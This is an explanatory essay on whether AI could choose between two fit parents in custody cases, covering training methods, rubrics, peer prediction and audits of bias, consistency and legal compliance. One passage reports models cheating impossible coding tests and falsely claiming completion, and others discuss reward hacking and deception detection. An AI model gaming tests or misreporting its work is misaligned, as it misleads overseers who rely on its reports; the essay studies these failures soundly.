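Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone recognizes one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. The custody choice between A and B fits this description if one home is better and judges tend to miss it. If neither home is better, it doesn't fit, because judges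 cannot be systematically wrong about a fact that does not exist.

### Copying past rulings

The simplest substitute is to train the model to predict what judges have decided. The developer gives it the file from an old case and scores the model by the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual ruling. A model that gave the ruling a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one that gave it 0.4 scores −0.92. The model does best on average when its probabilities match how often judges rule each way in similar cases.

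A model trained like this would send the girl wherever most judges had sent children in similar cases. It would be more consistent than the judges, since it could give the same answer whenever the facts were the same. But it would also copy their biases and could make them much worse.

A model that had perfectly learned the habits of the judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment would give a mother's request to move away with the children a 56% chance of approval and a father's a 42% chance. If a court used the model's more likely ruling each time, it would approve every such request from a mother and deny every one from a father, turning a 14-percentage-point difference in the judges' approval rates into an absolute rule. The court could avoid this by having the model choose rulings at random with the same probabilities, but that would reproduce all the judges' noise as well as their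 bias.

Deleting the parents' sex from the files would help only a little, since other details, such as who stopped working after the birth, often reveal it. The files also leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model trained on written opinions would learn to discuss every factor in the statute, because judges do so even when they followed a gut feeling about one of the parents.

### Human approval

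Developers can also ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then use its scores to train the first. A standard formula links the two:

probability that a reviewer prefers ruling 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of ruling 1 − score of ruling 2))

Suppose reviewers compare a ruling for A with an equally careful ruling for B, and 60% prefer the one for A. The reward model is then fitted to score that ruling about 0.41 higher, and training pushes the custody model toward A. If the developer had hired reviewers who cared more about schooling, and only 40% had preferred the ruling for A, the same procedure would have pushed the custody model toward B, even though both groups knew the same facts about the girl. Chambers's objection to an official view of children's welfare applies here too, because the model would be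 enforcing its reviewers' preferences.

Reviewers also respond to how a ruling sounds. A confident prediction that the girl will flourish with A may seem more helpful than an admission that nobody can tell. If reviewers usually prefer the prediction, training will teach the AI to leave out the admission, even though it is more accurate.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, develop this worry into a general argument about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some developers hope AI models will do much of this research and help judge whether the next, more capable model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a judgment could be badly wrong even if no model was trying to deceive anyone. When human judgment on a subject is flawed, human approval does not show that an answer is correct. Training on approval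 also removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Suppose 40 of every 100 draft custody rulings contain a mistake. Reviewers notice 30 of these mistakes, such as a wrong date for a hospital visit, and miss 10, such as a baseless forecast of how the girl will adjust. If training eliminates the 30, the rulings are better. But reviewers who used to catch three quarters of the mistakes now catch none, and may conclude that the model no longer makes any. If baseless forecasts also win reviewers' approval, training will make them more common.

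Bowkis and colleagues offer mostly reasoning rather than experiments, but they cite some behavior that fits their argument, from two models dating from the first half of 2026. When testers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. A court that asks an AI which of two fit parents is better may also be setting an impossible task, but it would not know this, and a confident answer would not reveal it.

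### What carries over from alignment research to custody

The point about approval applies fully to custody, where people can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a court starts with even odds that A's home is better, and each reliable report doubles those odds. Three independent reports would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the evaluator, the therapist and the teacher all relied on what A told them, their reports together are worth little more than one, and the odds should be about 2 to 1, or 67%. A court that counted the reports separately would be far too confident, even if each was accurate about what A said. A model trained on the approval of reviewers who made this mistake would learn to make it too.

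Bowkis and colleagues also point out that copies of one model share their errors. If every family court in a state used the same model, an error about small apartments, for example, would affect every family that lived in one. Individual judges also hold mistaken beliefs, but these differ from judge to judge.

Other parts of the argument do not transfer to custody decisions. One is the fear that a single wrong safety assessment could release a dangerous AI, with no chance to try again. A custody mistake harms one family, and the courts go on to decide thousands more cases. In most fields, this kind of repetition corrects errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 contradicted it. Family courts decide many cases but have no such experiment, so they could use a flawed model for decades without finding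 out.

Whether an AI model is secretly pursuing its own goals also has a true answer, even if it is hard to discover. Bowkis and colleagues can therefore propose practicing on problems with known answers, such as finished research projects that a model has not seen. Nobody has a comparable set of custody disputes between fit parents with known answers. On the other hand, they worry that future safety research may depend on arguments no human can follow, whereas a court can refuse to accept such arguments, and a parent who loses custody should get reasons that a person can understand.

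### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a general judgment into a list of criteria, and a model can grade thousands of answers against it. A simple one for custody rulings might give a quarter of a point for each of these:

- The ruling states each parent's share of past care correctly.
- It discusses the child's schooling.
- It reports the child's own wishes.
- It gives reasons for the choice of home.

Careful rulings for A and for B both score 1, so training on this rubric would produce well-organized rulings without favoring either parent. The developer could break the tie by adding a fifth criterion, that the ruling should put stability ahead of schooling, but A would then win because the developer had chosen a criterion that favors A.

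Even a sensible rubric can stop working as training goes on. Motwani and colleagues trained a small language model to write short stories, using a fixed rubric. Its score rose steadily almost to the maximum, but a stronger model judged that its stories did not become consistently better than the untrained version's. In another test, models trained on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 rounds of training and then declined.

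They got better results by changing two things. They had a frozen copy of the original model compare the stories in pairs, so a story that beat five of seven others on a criterion scored 5/7. They also began with one criterion and added another every 100 rounds, with the newest criterion always carrying half of the total weight. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. On a test of health advice, the method raised scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

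This is good evidence that training can improve answers that no program can check. The training worked because recognizing a good story is easier than writing one, even for the same model. A model can also recognize a clearly written ruling, so training could make its rulings clearer. But judges cannot tell which home is better, so there is no easier task for a model to learn from.

Comparing answers in pairs has another disadvantage in custody cases, because the grader must always pick a winner. Suppose the homes are equally good, but the grading model picks the ruling for A in 55 of 100 comparisons because of some accident in its training. Rulings for A then consistently score slightly above average, and enough training on these scores could lead the AI to rule for A almost every time.

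*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways rubrics fail, including a mathematical limit. For any fixed list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that the rubric's scores do not track at all. A particular rubric may still be useful, but somebody needs separate evidence that it measures the right thing. One business study compared rubric scores with actual sales and found that some of the criteria were almost unrelated to sales. Nobody can check a custody rubric this way, because there is no comparable measure of how well a childhood went.

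In a legal test the survey also covers, rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true ranking of the answers by quality, while direct comparisons correlated at 0.91. Lawyers may recognize good work without being able to list what makes it good. Mnookin's critics could say the same of experienced judges, but the legal test had a ranking to compare the scores with.

Chen and colleagues describe counting errors when a task has no single right answer, an approach that suits custody better. People who disagree about the best answer may still agree about bad ones, as they do about homes that endanger a child. A grader could subtract points if a ruling misstates the evidence, ignores a police report or relies on a parent's sex. Training would then steer the model away from indefensible rulings, but it would not favor a ruling for A over a ruling for B if neither contained errors.

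Whoever writes the rubric would have considerable power, so the groups that have fought for decades over custody statutes would have good reason to fight over the rubric too. The writer might also use that power without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues report that small, natural-looking changes to a rubric's wording reduced accuracy on a targeted subject by up to 27.9%, while results on the usual tests hardly changed. When developers trained a model on the altered grades, it kept the bias even after they replaced the rubric.

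### Scoring the steps of reasoning

A developer could grade each step that leads to a ruling instead of the whole ruling. In mathematics, however, the scores for the steps usually come from the final answer, so checking the process still depends on checking the outcome.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, describe the usual method. A model finishes the same partial solution several times, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. They add a bonus for the result:

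score of a step = r + γ^k × z

Here r is the score for the step itself, k is the number of steps remaining, and z is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The discount γ is below 1, so earlier steps get a smaller bonus for a right answer. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and two steps remain, the step scores 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 if the final answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Shen and colleagues average this score over several attempts.

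In custody decisions, nobody can supply a value for z. For subjects without checkable answers, Shen and colleagues use another model as the judge, after adjusting it to match a small number of human ratings. A step counts as good if the judge approves of most of the answers it leads to. When finishing the task many times is impractical, as in tutoring a real student, the judge rates the unfinished conversation. In both cases, the score is again a form of approval.

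A ruling for A might go through these four steps:

| Step | What could check it |
|---|---|
| A did 70% of the daily care | Records and witnesses |
| The girl is now closer to A than to B | Observation, up to a point |
| She will be more secure with A than with B | Nothing, since she can live only one of the two lives |
| Security matters more than achievement | Nothing |

Scoring the steps would help with the factual claims at the start, and might teach a model not to infer a whole custody schedule from a child clinging to her mother's leg. But the choice between A and B depends on the last two steps. A judging model that usually gives high scores to rulings that favor stability will mark "security matters more" as sound reasoning, and a different judge would pass the opposite step.

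Shen and colleagues' model offers a partial remedy because it has a separate output layer for each objective, and users can change the layers' weights without retraining it. A custody model built this way could have one layer trained toward security and another toward achievement. A judge would then have to state openly how much weight each deserved, which is better than leaving it to instinct, but the training would not determine whether a weight should be 50% or 70%.

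### Compliance with a written rule

If the legislature has adopted a precise rule, a developer can train the model to follow it. A program could score an answer by subtracting the distance between the proposed share of time and the share the rule requires:

score = 1 − |proposed share with A − required share with A|

The table uses the same shares as the earlier bargaining example, in which a primary caretaker who wins custody has the child 87% of the time.

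| Proposed share with A | Score under the primary-caretaker rule | Score under the approximation rule | Score under the equal-time presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **87%** | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| **70%** | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **50%** | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

This turns custody into something close to a verifiable task. The score measures whether the model applied the rule, and everyone can see that the legislature chose the rule. None of the other substitutes makes the source of the answer as clear. But if a court already knows that A did 70% of the care, it can apply the approximation rule with simple arithmetic and doesn't need an AI.

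An AI would be useful for establishing the facts and recognizing exceptions, but compliance is much harder to score in those tasks. Two models could both follow the statute and reach different results unless it settles whether hours spent on laundry count as care. A model could also earn a high score by adjusting its account of the facts to fit the schedule it proposed, so the developer would have to score its findings separately.

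The method fails when the written rule is the best-interests standard. Chen and colleagues note that developers already derive rubrics from statutes, and a rubric could check that a ruling discusses every factor in a state's list. But a ruling for A and a ruling for B can both pass that check, as judges' opinions have shown for years.

### Training on tasks that can be checked

The remaining hope is that a model trained on enough checkable tasks will develop good general judgment. Karpathy describes this as relying on the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". A developer might train a model to find contradictions in testimony, forecast which parents will move, and use family diaries to estimate who did the childcare, then ask it about A and B.

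Some of these skills would probably carry over. A model that had learned to notice contradictions would probably notice them in a custody file. But no one could test whether it had also learned to choose the better home, because the test would require cases where the better home is known. Bowkis and colleagues call this the central difficulty with such training. They add that good writing by AI models does not show that judgment carries over to hard-to-supervise tasks, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers have trained models on those judgments.

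The choice of practice task can also bias the model. Suppose a developer rewards it for custody arrangements that keep families out of court for the next two years, which is easy to check. Richer parents can more often afford to return to court. If 30% of families return when the richer parent loses and 10% return when the poorer parent loses, the model will learn to favor the richer parent. It would place the daughter with B because B could afford to sue, and the developer would score that as a success.

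### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others say, without comparing it to the truth. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody could check those answers, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

Each round involves three roles. The source is the respondent whose answer the method is scoring. The target is another respondent who answered the same question. The expert, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's actual answer was, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

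score = log(probability after seeing the source's answer) − log(probability before)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. An answer that lowers the probability to 0.2 scores about −0.92, and one that leaves it unchanged scores 0. The respondents take turns as source and target, and the method adds up the results. The expert is always a separate model, and its own score is highest on average when it gives its true probabilities.

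To see why honesty pays, suppose two reviewers each name A or B, either answer is equally likely beforehand, and honest reviewers agree 80% of the time. The expert knows this and assumes that both are honest. If the other reviewer answers honestly, the source can expect the following:

| What the source does | How often the answers match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports honestly** | 80% | 0.19 |
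| **Answers at random** | 50% | −0.22 |
| **Reports the opposite** | 20% | −0.64 |

Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their first theorem assumes that all the respondents and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of honest answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can raise their average reward by departing from it alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. But another equilibrium can give the same reward. For example, if all the reviewers swapped A and B, and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well.

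Real people and models do not share all their beliefs, so a second theorem relaxes that assumption. It requires many respondents and experts, drawn from the same population, whose beliefs differ only within limits. Under these conditions, a respondent can gain only a small amount by lying. For a question with two answers and moderate disagreement, the paper's formula requires about 1,300 respondents and 1,300 experts to keep that gain to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Neither theorem protects against respondents who coordinate their lies.

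The method still worked in experiments with far smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The only expert was a model about one-sixtieth the size. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

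In separate tests, models that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. This seems to be because a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and relies heavily on the source, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

Two other results are less encouraging for custody. The correlation between a model's scores and its accuracy varied by subject, from about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Scores also depended on who else was answering. In one set-up with four respondents, a single deceptive respondent scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive answers scored better once they made up half of the group. Using a much smaller expert made the method more resistant,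 though not completely.

Peer prediction could be useful for some questions in a custody case. Suppose a court asks a teacher, a babysitter and a neighbor which parent usually collected the girl from school. Their answers will help predict one another because all three saw the same events, and a witness who lied to help B would usually lose points. Peer prediction might also discourage evaluators from slanting their reports toward the parent who is paying them.

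Reviewers asked which home is better, however, may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the girl. Suppose they watch recordings of both parents and tend to favor the one with the more educated accent, much as the trial judge in Garska v. McCoy counted the father's better English in his favor. If this makes them agree 80% of the time, and the expert has not seen the recordings, each averages 0.19 for honestly reporting a prejudiced opinion. A reviewer who ignores the accents and studies the record of care, but agrees with the others only half the time, averages −0.22 if the expert assumes that all reviewers judge alike, so a model trained on these scores would learn to favor the parent with the more educated accent.

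The theorems do not rule this out, because an honest answer, as defined there, is whatever the respondent believes. The method would also miss a prejudice that everyone shares in every case, but for a different reason. If all the reviewers always chose the mother, the expert would predict this without reading anyone's answer, and every score would be 0. The scores would also average 0 if the reviewers had no common leaning and no fact to go on, because one reviewer's guess would not help predict another's.

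If reviewers do score well on A and B, they must be responding to something in common, which could be a fact about the family or a prejudice about accents. Changing the accents in the recordings and asking the reviewers again could help show which it is.

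## Auditing an AI when no outcome can be scored

An auditor can test the reviewers by changing the accents in a recording and asking them again, even though nobody knows which parent is better. A court that wanted to use an AI for cases like that of Parents A and B would need many tests of this kind. It could carry out a process check, which looks at how the decision-maker arrived at its decisions, but not an outcome check, which judges decisions by their results.

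### Judging decisions without results

When people know how a decision turned out, they often give the result too much weight in judging it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a risky heart operation. Some participants read that the patient survived and others that he died. The doctor knew the same things in both versions, but participants rated the decision higher when the patient lived.

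Results are good evidence when there are many of them. A surgeon who loses far more patients than colleagues with similar cases is probably doing something wrong. But an evaluator who already knows everything the surgeon knew learns nothing more from the result of one operation about whether the choice was sensible. If the daughter of A and B is unhappy at fifteen, people will be tempted to blame whoever placed her with A, although she might have been unhappier with B.

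The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result:

- In perfect procedural justice, people know what the right result is and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will be equal.
- In imperfect procedural justice, there is a right result but no sure way to reach it. A criminal court should convict only the guilty, but it sometimes convicts the innocent.
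- In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the right result. When gamblers make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair because the bets were.

A custody decision resembles the criminal trial if one home is better for the girl, and is closer to the fair bets if neither is. In the second case, the result can be fair only if people actually followed the procedure, so the court needs a reliable record of what they did. Somebody also has to argue that the procedure itself is fair, because people could faithfully follow an unfair one, such as always choosing the richer parent.

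The noise audit, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein developed in *Noise* (2021), can reveal problems in a decision process even when nobody knows the right answers. An organization gives the same cases to several of its professionals and measures how much their answers differ. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same policy to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

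A standard formula explains why reducing noise can help even when nobody knows the right answer:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an AI is asked repeatedly how much of the girl's time should go to A. Its answers average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the best share is 70%, the average squared error is 10² = 100. If the best share is 50%, the error is 20² + 10² = 500. Removing the scatter without changing the average lowers the error by 100 in both cases.

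This argument assumes that some share is best. If none is, the scatter is not an error, although it is still unfair for identical families to get different rulings. The formula also does not apply to a choice between two homes. An AI that picks the better home in 40% of runs would be wrong every time if it always gave its most common answer.

### Seven tests for one file

An auditor could apply the same idea to an AI by changing the file on A and B in controlled ways.

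| Test | Change to the file | What a bad result would show |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat the file** | None | Chance affects where the girl lives |
| **Exchange the sexes** | A is the mother in one copy and the father in another | The AI relies on a parent's sex |
| **Reverse the order** | B's facts come first | The order of the pages affects the ruling |
| **Alter an irrelevant fact** | B's birthday moves from March to October | The AI relies on something nobody would defend |
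| **Alter a relevant fact** | The parent who won has repeatedly injured the girl | The AI ignores danger, if that parent still wins |
| **Check a stated rule** | The law requires the approximation rule | The AI does not apply the law |
| **Vary the arguments** | A more skillful lawyer writes B's statement | The ruling depends partly on the lawyer |

A bad result on any of the first six tests would justify refusing to use the AI until somebody fixed the fault, even if the court did not know where the girl should live. The last test is harder to interpret because a good decision-maker should respond to a good argument.

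A good result supports a much weaker conclusion than a bad one. Suppose an auditor swaps the parents' sexes in 300 files and the ruling never changes. The true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would leave only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But this estimate applies only to families like those in the files. If none of the files involved a stay-at-home father, the AI might still treat such fathers unfairly.

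To test whether an AI responds to relevant facts, the auditor needs cases in which people agree on how those facts should change the decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a test that starts with requests on which a model was undecided and adds near-copies whose facts called for approval or denial under the rules. A custody auditor could likewise start with a file on which an AI's answers are split between A and B, then write one copy in which A is dangerous and another in which B is.

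Someone independent has to label the copies. In part of that experiment, the labels came from two matching decisions by the model DeepSeek. Such labels are convenient, but if DeepSeek misunderstands a rule, its labels will reflect that error.

### Repeating the same file

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same file can produce different rulings. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 500 questions drawn from federal appeals in which the judges had split. Each model answered each question twenty times, with settings that should have made its answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 still gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

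Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to Judge Shull and his coin. The models are worse than the coin in one respect, because parents who watch a coin toss know that the odds are even, while nobody chooses or announces the odds in a model's answers. One family might face odds of 50 to 50 and a similar family 95 to 5.

An auditor may also need more than twenty runs of the same case to tell whether a model's decision is stable. If a model would send the girl to B in 5% of runs, twenty runs would all favor A about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was stable. With sixty runs, the chance of this mistake falls to about 5%. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* selected 65 requests that DeepSeek had approved in one to three of four decisions (25% to 75%). When each request was run 34 more times, only 24 of the 65 stayed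 in that range.

Some newer models are also unstable. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) repeatedly gave twenty model set-ups the facts of fifteen hard appeals without any arguments. Some set-ups were the same model with more or less time to reason. The most consistent, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave its usual answer 97% of the time, and the least consistent, Magistral Small, did so 71% of the time.

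### The Czech custody study

*Gender Bias in LLMs*, a study by Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an audit of AI custody decisions. The researchers wrote a file about a couple in the Czech city of Brno with a daughter born in 2013 and a son born in 2016. Eve had taken parental leave with both children while Adam worked. Both parents now worked full-time, and Adam earned slightly more. In a neutral version, Adam became "Parent1" and Eve "Parent2".

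Each file ended with one of nine risk factors, such as depression or heroin use, attributed to one parent or the other. The researchers told the model to apply Czech law and state what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent, "without giving options". They ran every combination twenty times on each of four models (Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano), or 720 runs per model.

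The table gives the average share of time, across all four models, for the parent with the risk factor.

| Risk factor | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinical depression, treated** | 47.4% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| **Injecting heroin** | 15.0% | 12.9% | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| **Heavy drinking** | 30.2% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| **Large secret debts** | 48.1% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
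| **Gaming most of the night** | 39.4% | 43.5% | 40.6% | 41.9% |
| **Repeatedly injuring the children** | 2.6% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| **Repeatedly injuring the other parent** | 22.2% | 39.4% | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| **Controlling the children's contacts** | 35.9% | 45.0% | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| **Moving the children to Prague without consent** | 43.2% | 63.5% | 46.1% | 59.2% |

The models passed a rough version of the relevant-fact test. They cut a parent's time sharply for heroin use and barely for treated depression. But Eve received more time than Adam with every risk factor except heroin, and the gap was largest for some of the most serious factors.

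The gap between Adam and Eve does not come only from their names. Parent2 also took the leave, earned less and came second in the file. To estimate what the names added, one can subtract the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 from the gap between Eve and Adam. These are the results in percentage points, averaged over the risk factors:

| Model | Eve minus Adam | Parent2 minus Parent1 | Left for the names |
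|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 nano** | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| **Llama 3.3** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more than the neutral baseline, but Llama gave her 40.7% on average, less than the 41.6% it gave the neutrally labelled Parent2. The subtraction also separates two risk factors that have similar gaps in the first table. For injuring the other parent, the names account for the whole gap of 17 points. For the move to Prague, 13 of the 20 points remain with neutral labels, so most of the gap probably comes from something else in the file, such as the parental leave. The subtraction is imperfect because a model may infer that the parent who took leave is the mother.

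Some of the results are strange enough to need checking. Claude Haiku gave Eve 68% of the parenting time when she was beating her husband, but gave Parent2 30% for the same conduct. This may be an extreme bias, but a program that recorded the father's share as the mother's would produce much the same result. When Eve was injuring the children, GPT-5 nano gave her an average of 5.5%, with a wide spread. Eighteen answers of 0%, one of 10% and one of 100% would fit those figures. A court's auditor should keep the full text of every answer. The researchers generally did not do this for successful answers, so it would be hard to establish whether the model really recommended giving an abusive mother all of the time.

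The researchers got no usable percentage in 386 of the 2,880 runs (13%). The failure rate ranged from 9% for Llama to 20% for Gemini. Missing answers could distort the averages if they were more common for one parent, but the counts were similar (93 for Adam, 97 for Eve, 94 for Parent1 and 102 for Parent2).

Harašta and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not claim to have shown what caused the differences. They reported averages and spreads but no significance tests. They always put Adam or Parent1 first, so order might explain part of the gap. They also point out that people associate some of the risk factors, such as violence, with men. Twenty runs give a better estimate of how a model treats this one family, but no evidence about how it treats others.

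The study is also limited as a guide to cases like that of A and B, because every file included a risk factor and the models never had to choose between two parents with nothing against them. The researchers required a clear percentage, so a model could list its uncertainties but could not decline to choose. The results are good evidence that a court should test any such model for sex bias before using it, but they do not establish how the current, much larger models would treat A and B.

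### Whether a model follows the law

When the law gives a definite answer, an auditor can check a ruling directly. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) did this with an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 American federal judges. The judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to the case of a woman severely injured in a car that a friend was driving. Her pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Kansas capped damages for such losses at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap.

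| Where the court sits | What its law requires | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming** | The law of the state where the accident happened | Kansas | Nebraska |
| **South Dakota** | The law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case | Nebraska | Kansas |

The experimenters also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, which produced eight versions of the case. The judges followed the law in 52% of cases. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents and ran each version 25 times, and it followed the law in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or the model.

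The judges tended to err against the cap. Only 31% applied it, although the law required it in 46% of their cases, and they avoided it more often in South Dakota. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and that South Dakota's vaguer test gave them room to avoid the cap.

The experiment cannot show that vagueness was the reason. Wyoming has a precise rule and South Dakota a loose standard, but the two states also tell judges to look at different things. A judge who always preferred the law of the place of the accident would seem obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota, even if the law's precision did not affect her decisions. Klerman and Spamann recognized this confound.

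The South Dakota answers are also open to doubt. Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both people lived as the only correct choice. Posner and Saran disagree, because courts applying the standard must also consider where the injury and the conduct happened. A judge who chose the law of the accident's state may have used her discretion properly. If so, the model's perfect score in South Dakota means only that it always applied the standard as the experimenters did.

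The Wyoming cases don't raise this doubt, because the rule and the place of the accident settle the answer. A custody case would also have a settled answer if the legislature adopted the approximation rule and the parents agreed that A had done 70% of the care. GPT-5's results suggest that a model could apply such a rule reliably, although eight versions of one dispute are a narrow test. The results are not evidence that it could find the better home under the best-interests standard, where the experimenters would have had no correct answer to score it against.

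On the same case, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but Llama 4 Maverick did so in 75% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. Repeating the same file would not have revealed this error, because the model was consistent within each state.

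Following the law is not always the same as judging well. In another experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 federal judges. Some versions described the defendant as remorseful and others as unrepentant, which had no bearing on the legal question. The judges tended to favor the remorseful defendant, whereas GPT-4o, like law students before it, followed precedent and ignored his remorse. An auditor would count this as a good result on the irrelevant-fact test. A critic could reply that experienced judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law to avoid injustice, and that a model that never does so will be worse in cases that legislators failed to foresee.

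### Deciding which rules to check

Before auditing compliance, somebody has to decide which parts of the law a simple program can check. A program can easily check "A parent must give 60 days' notice before moving," but checking "Each parent must support the child's relationship with the other" requires judgment. One option is to let an AI sort the rules into these two groups.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) found that models are bad at judging whether a program can check a condition. Rhodes, who works for Confidential Core AI, asked four models to sort 832 conditions taken from regulations and other sources. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on legal text. Of 231 conditions from the European Union's AI Act and American financial guidance, Llama 3.1 classified 145 as checkable by a program, while GPT-4o classified only 41 that way.

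The models' ranking changed on a set of rules for an AI agent that handles credit, where GPT-4o was the most likely to label a matter of judgment as checkable. All four models made this mistake more often there, probably because the rules mentioned database fields, such as whether the customer's consent was "logged". A program can easily read such a field, but if the agent fills it in, the program checks only what the agent recorded. In a custody case, a program could confirm that a parent had ticked a box marked "supports contact", but not how the parent had behaved.

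Auditors can sometimes test an AI by hiding a known answer and asking the AI to predict it. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed to something unusual.

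A custody auditor could similarly remove a school's record of who collected the girl, ask an AI to infer it from the other documents, and check the answer against the record. Hiding the judge's ruling would only test whether the AI agreed with the judge, because choosing a home doesn't make it better for the child. Contracts differ in this respect, since the parties settle what their deal is by signing.

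### Skillful arguments

If B can afford a better lawyer than A, the girl's home may depend on B's money even when the AI ignores B's income. Suttle and Lillis tested how much models respond to an advocate's skill, using fifteen appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and the twenty set-ups acted as judge. The advocates argued both sides equally often on average, so each should have won about half the time if skill made no difference.

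They measured a judge's persuadability by a simple formula:

persuadability = (wins for one advocate − wins for the other) ÷ (2 × number of cases)

Persuadability is always given as a positive number. If the stronger advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the weaker wins 25, persuadability is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's success rate. For the most unequal pair of advocates, the models acting as judge scored between 0.13 and 0.41, so the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

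A low persuadability score can be a sign of poor judgment. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable model when it was given both sides, apparently because it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its earlier ruling, it reversed that ruling 82% of the time. Changing the order of the parties changed 58% of its rulings, compared with 11% for the steadiest models and about 50% for a coin toss.

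Some models were also more likely to change a ruling when a party replied to it. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% of cases when it read a one-sided argument on its own, and in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier ruling. Two versions of GPT-5.1 changed their rulings less often when the argument came as a reply. A family court using a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have to stop both parents from continuing the conversation after the ruling, or the more persistent parent would have an advantage.

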